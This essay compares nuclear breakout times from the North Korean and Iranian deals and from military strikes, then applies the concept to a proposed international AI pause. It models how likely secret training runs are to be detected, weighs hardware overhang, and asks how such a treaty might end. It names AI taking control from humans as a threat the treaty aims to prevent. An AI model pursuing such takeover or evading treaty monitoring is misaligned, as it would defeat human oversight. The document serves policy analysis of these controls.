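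In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded reactor fuel containing enough plutonium for another five or six nuclear weapons, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. That October the two countries signed the Agreed Framework instead. North Korea shut down the reactor and stopped building two larger ones, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. In return the United States promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

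The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and tested a bomb less than four years later. If it had also needed four years without the freeze, starting in 1994, it would have tested in about 1998, so the freeze delayed the test by about eight years. The true delay may be shorter, because North Korean engineers could keep working on the other parts of a weapon during the freeze, and without that preparation they might have needed more than four years.

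The freeze probably had a larger effect on the number of bombs. According to the Congressional Research Service, US officials said in 2004 that North Korea might have made six to eight from the fuel it had kept in storage. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea who had helped negotiate the deal, thought North Korea could have had as many as 100 by 2003 without it. His figure assumes that both of the larger reactors would have been finished and would have worked. Sokolski (2002), in *Beyond the Agreed Framework*, reports a bolder claim by the deal's defenders, that North Korea would otherwise be free to make 50 bombs a year. But the basic point doesn't depend on these forecasts. 38 North's *Revisiting the Agreed Framework* (2015) points out that analysts had a good idea how much plutonium was in the spent fuel, even though they didn't know how much North Korea had already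 separated.

The NPT deserves part of the credit for the freeze, because its inspectors had shown that North Korea's declaration was false. But the freeze came from a separate bargain, made under the threat of force. A critic at the Hoover Institution objected that the United States had overlooked a flagrant violation and paid generously for the delay, partly in the hope that North Korea would mellow or collapse while the new reactors were being built. North Korea did neither, and although the deal gained several years, nobody had a reliable plan for using them.

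### A year's warning from Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. How fast a country can make bomb material depends mainly on how much uranium it has, how far it has enriched it, and how many centrifuges it runs. The deal limited all three. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*, Iran would have needed two to three months before the deal to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and American officials said its compliance raised this to a year.

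According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2024), the negotiators designed the limits to keep Iran at least a year away for at least ten years, although the agreement doesn't state that figure. The limits held for about three and a half years. They took effect in January 2016, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In March 2022 a State Department official estimated that Iran might need as little as one week.

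Some of the lost time could not be recovered, because Iran had learned to enrich to 60% and run more advanced centrifuges. CSIS's *Iran’s Evolving Nuclear Program and Implications for U.S. Policy* warned that this knowledge could make a one-year breakout time unattainable. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) says that a return to the deal would have restored less than a year of breakout time.

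Nobody can say whether the deal delayed an Iranian bomb, because nobody knows whether Iran would have built one. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA think Iran stopped developing a warhead in 2003, and American analysts doubted that Iran had mastered all the technology. The deal did provide warning. Inspectors would almost certainly have noticed an attempt to make bomb material at the declared plants. If they had noticed within a month, governments would have had eleven months to respond. The deal offered less protection against a secret plant, which the Congressional Research Service considers the more likely route.

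### What bombing has gained

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started operating. Defenders of the strike point out that Iraq never replaced the reactor and still had no bomb in 1991. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Iraq had no organised weapons programme until the attack prompted it to start one in secret. Both can be right, because the strike forced Iraq onto the slower route of enriching uranium but may also have made it much more determined. Iraq would have had to make plutonium in a reactor that French technicians and IAEA inspectors were visiting, but after the strike it worked at sites that the agency knew nothing about.

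The latest estimates for Iran suggest a modest gain. Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build it in about three to six months, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. After that month's strikes, they estimated nine months to a year, a gain of three to nine months. Two months into the 2026 war, the estimate had not changed. The new strikes had concentrated on conventional forces, and as far as anyone knew, Iran still had its enriched uranium.

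Analysts outside government give both shorter and longer figures. The physicist James Acton thought in August 2026 that Iran could build a bomb in under a year if left alone, and perhaps much sooner, according to bb.lv's *Иран сохранил запасы урана для 10 ядерных бомб* (2026). Ephraim Asculai, who spent decades at Israel's atomic energy commission, said in Arutz Sheva's *The threat from Isfahan* that the damage might delay Iran by no more than another two or three years. His estimate is for the whole programme, which would take longer to rebuild than one bomb would take to make from the existing uranium. Israel has also killed leading Iranian scientists, which makes every estimate less certain.

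Most of the 60% uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without heavy equipment if they could reach them. Ynetnews' *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an estimate that 265 to 287 kg may be buried at Isfahan, with the rest at two other bombed sites. The IAEA cannot check this, and by November it was "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant it has never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

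This loss of access offsets some of the gain, because the time governments have to act is the breakout time minus the time they take to notice. If shutting out inspectors delays detection by more than three months, governments have less time to act when a bomb is nine months away than they had when it was six months away and inspectors were present.

The strikes may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. Sharifi's *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* describes lawmakers and security officials calling for one, which was once taboo. Their opponents reply that any attempt would bring more strikes before Iran could finish. Western officials now rate the risk of a secret Iranian bomb higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*, though the outlet gives little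 evidence.

### Setting AI limits by breakout time

A proposal posted online in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, would borrow the design of the Iran deal for an AI pause. It would start from a length of time and work backwards to decide what to permit, whereas most draft treaties set a limit on chips or training compute. Governments would permit an AI system only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach a gravely dangerous one. The proposal defines this as AI that could take control from humans, fully automate AI research, or help someone carry out a biological attack.

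The author's goal is one year, which would give slow institutions time to react, but the author asks for more because the estimates are so uncertain. If they are off by a factor of three, governments that aim for three years might get only one, and those that aim for one year might get four months. Even that margin may be too small, since estimates of how fast training methods improve differ by far more. Analysts can calculate breakout time for uranium from quantities they can measure, but they can't measure how far away the dangerous AI system is because nobody has built it.

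Governments could lengthen breakout time by tightening the limit to allow fewer chips or only weaker models. If someone leaked a 20% more efficient training method, governments might order companies to delete their best permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone published a model above the limit, governments would reduce the number of chips that any one company or government could hold.

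The author admits that a better AI model helps its developers build the next one, whereas enriched uranium does not make centrifuges work faster. Suppose each fifth of the way to a dangerous system takes half as long as the previous fifth. If going from 60% to 80% takes two years, the last fifth takes one. A limit at 80% would then give a breakout time of one year, and a limit at 60% would give three.

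Enrichment is a closer parallel than the author suggests, because most of the work comes early. Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than nine-tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade. So a limit on enrichment also has to be well below the forbidden level, and the Iran deal set it at 3.67%.

The proposal is demanding because its author thinks fully automated AI research is only one to two years away at the present rate. That is already too close, so companies would have to delete some existing models, including at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. But governments cannot recall models that anyone can download, and the author estimates that these are only six to eight months behind the leading models. Even if companies deleted every model better than those, fully automated research would be 18 to 32 months away at the present rate, which may fall short of the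 target of 24 to 36 months. Strict limits on chips might make up the difference, because a secret team with few chips would progress more slowly than today's whole industry.

### Why long programmes are easier to catch

Breakout time matters because a violator who needs longer is more likely to be discovered. Suppose a hidden site has a 20% chance of being discovered in each quarter, independent of the other quarters. It stays hidden for one quarter with probability 0.8, and for two years with probability 0.8^8, or about 0.17. The table shows the chance of discovery before the work is finished, at this detection rate and at a lower and a higher one.

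| Length of secret work | 10% per quarter | 20% per quarter | 40% per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| One year | 34% | 59% | 87% |
| Two years | 57% | 83% | 98% |
| Three years | 72% | 93% | More than 99% |

If the chance of detection is 20% every three months, enforcement would probably catch a programme that needed two or three years of experiments, but would miss four out of five single runs lasting three months. The difference grows when the time governments need to respond is included. If they need six months to stop a site after discovering it, they have to discover a two-year programme within its first 18 months, and they have a 74% chance of doing so. The chance of stopping a programme in time falls to 36% if it lasts one year and to zero for a three-month run.

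Before the training run, a violator has to obtain chips, install them and recruit engineers, and could be discovered at each step. A short run could therefore follow a long period of detectable preparation, unless the violator had set the equipment aside before the treaty began.

The assumption of independence makes inspections look more effective than they are. Suppose half of all hidden sites have a 40% chance of discovery each quarter and inspectors have no way of finding the other half. The average chance in the first quarter is still 20%, but after two years about 51% of the sites remain hidden, instead of the 17% expected if every site had a 20% chance each quarter. Sites that stay hidden for a long time are mostly those that inspectors cannot find.

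Iraq's secret enrichment programme lasted for most of the 1980s. If a secret programme had a 20% chance of being discovered each quarter, it would stay hidden for eight years less than one time in a thousand. The real chance under the old safeguards must have been much lower, at least for Iraq. No AI inspectorate has a record from which to estimate its own chance of discovering a violation.

### What researchers would do with the time

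Supporters mainly want the time for safety research. They also need it to improve the treaty, because chips that count their own operations could take five and a half to eight years to develop and install. On that schedule, a treaty that lasted only three years would end before these chips, its best monitoring tools, were in place.

Critics doubt that safety research would progress much during a ban. One argued in 2023 that researchers learn to control AI by building a system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, so a ban would leave them studying models they could already control. The critic pointed to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had no capable general model to study and worked mostly on theory. In the critic's view, this work achieved little, and useful methods, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, came later.

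A treaty supporter in another online debate used the same method to argue the opposite. The method began as safety research but also led to ChatGPT, so safety work that makes models more useful can speed up the race it is supposed to make safer. The example supports both arguments, because researchers needed large models to develop the method and companies used it to sell more capable ones.

The critic's objection has weakened since 2023, when a pause would have frozen AI at about the level of GPT-4. Researchers now have far more capable models, which MIRI's draft would let people keep using. Researchers would have plenty to study for several years, though they might learn less each year. The objection is stronger against the breakout-time proposal, which would require deleting the models that most resemble the dangerous ones.

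### Would progress leap forward afterwards?

The same critic warned of a "hardware overhang". If chips kept improving during a ban, developers could use all the improvements at once when it ended. AI would then advance in a sudden jump, when safety researchers most need it to advance gradually. The critic assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years.

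In an online debate, one participant cited the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, which held back battleship building while aircraft kept improving. The participant said the United States began the Second World War with seven large aircraft carriers and added 27 during it. Another objected that the war was the reason, and that the country would have built many carriers even without the treaties. A researcher who looked for similar catch-up in other technologies found it uncommon. Land speed records were a partial exception, but the catch-up did not last. The historical evidence for an overhang is therefore weak, although few important technologies have ever been paused in this way.

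Even a large jump would not cancel the whole delay. Suppose that without a treaty, developers use four times as much compute each year and improve their methods threefold, a combined gain of 12 times. During a ten-year ban, chips become 16 times better value and secret or leaked research still improves methods by 1.5 times a year. The stored-up gain is

16 × 1.5^10 ≈ 920

which is about 2.7 years of ordinary progress at 12 times a year. The ban would still have gained more than seven years, but developers might use up those 2.7 years of progress within months. The jump would be larger if companies had spent the ban building more data centers to run permitted models, since they could switch those to training.

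A treaty can reduce the problem by restricting chip research, as MIRI's draft does, and by raising the limits in steps. The critic expected governments to lift the limits quickly or haphazardly instead, because the decision would become a political fight largely unrelated to the state of safety research.

### How supporters expect the treaty to end

In early 2026 a participant in an online discussion complained that advocates treat a treaty as a permanent solution, even though better methods and chips would keep making secret training easier. Supporters replied that hardly anyone on their side considers a ban permanent. They expect it to last while people prepare something more stable, but they disagree about what that would be.

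Some want a crash programme to make adult humans more intelligent, so that people can learn to build safe AI before the treaty breaks down. This would require a major advance in biology on a deadline. Others expect to hand over to AI systems that people have learned to trust, and one supporter described an unpublished plan to do this after only about a decade of limits. With a fixed cap, a thousandfold margin below the danger point would last ten years only if the compute needed for a given ability fell by no more than half each year. That is the slow end of current estimates, so the plan would need an effective research ban or a cap that kept falling.

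Governments would also have to agree that the replacement was safe. The United States and China might judge the same evidence differently, particularly if one of them expected to lead once the limits ended. The 2023 critic feared instead that a body powerful enough to enforce the ban worldwide could make itself permanent and become a tyranny.

Nuclear agreements have varied in how long they last. The main limits in the Iran deal had expiry dates, and New START expired without a successor. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. How long the limits in an AI treaty between two great powers lasted would depend heavily on what happened if the two disagreed about keeping them. If renewal required both to consent, either could end the limits before safety researchers were ready. Under a rule that the limits stayed until both agreed to lift them,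 either could keep them in force for as long as the treaty lasted.
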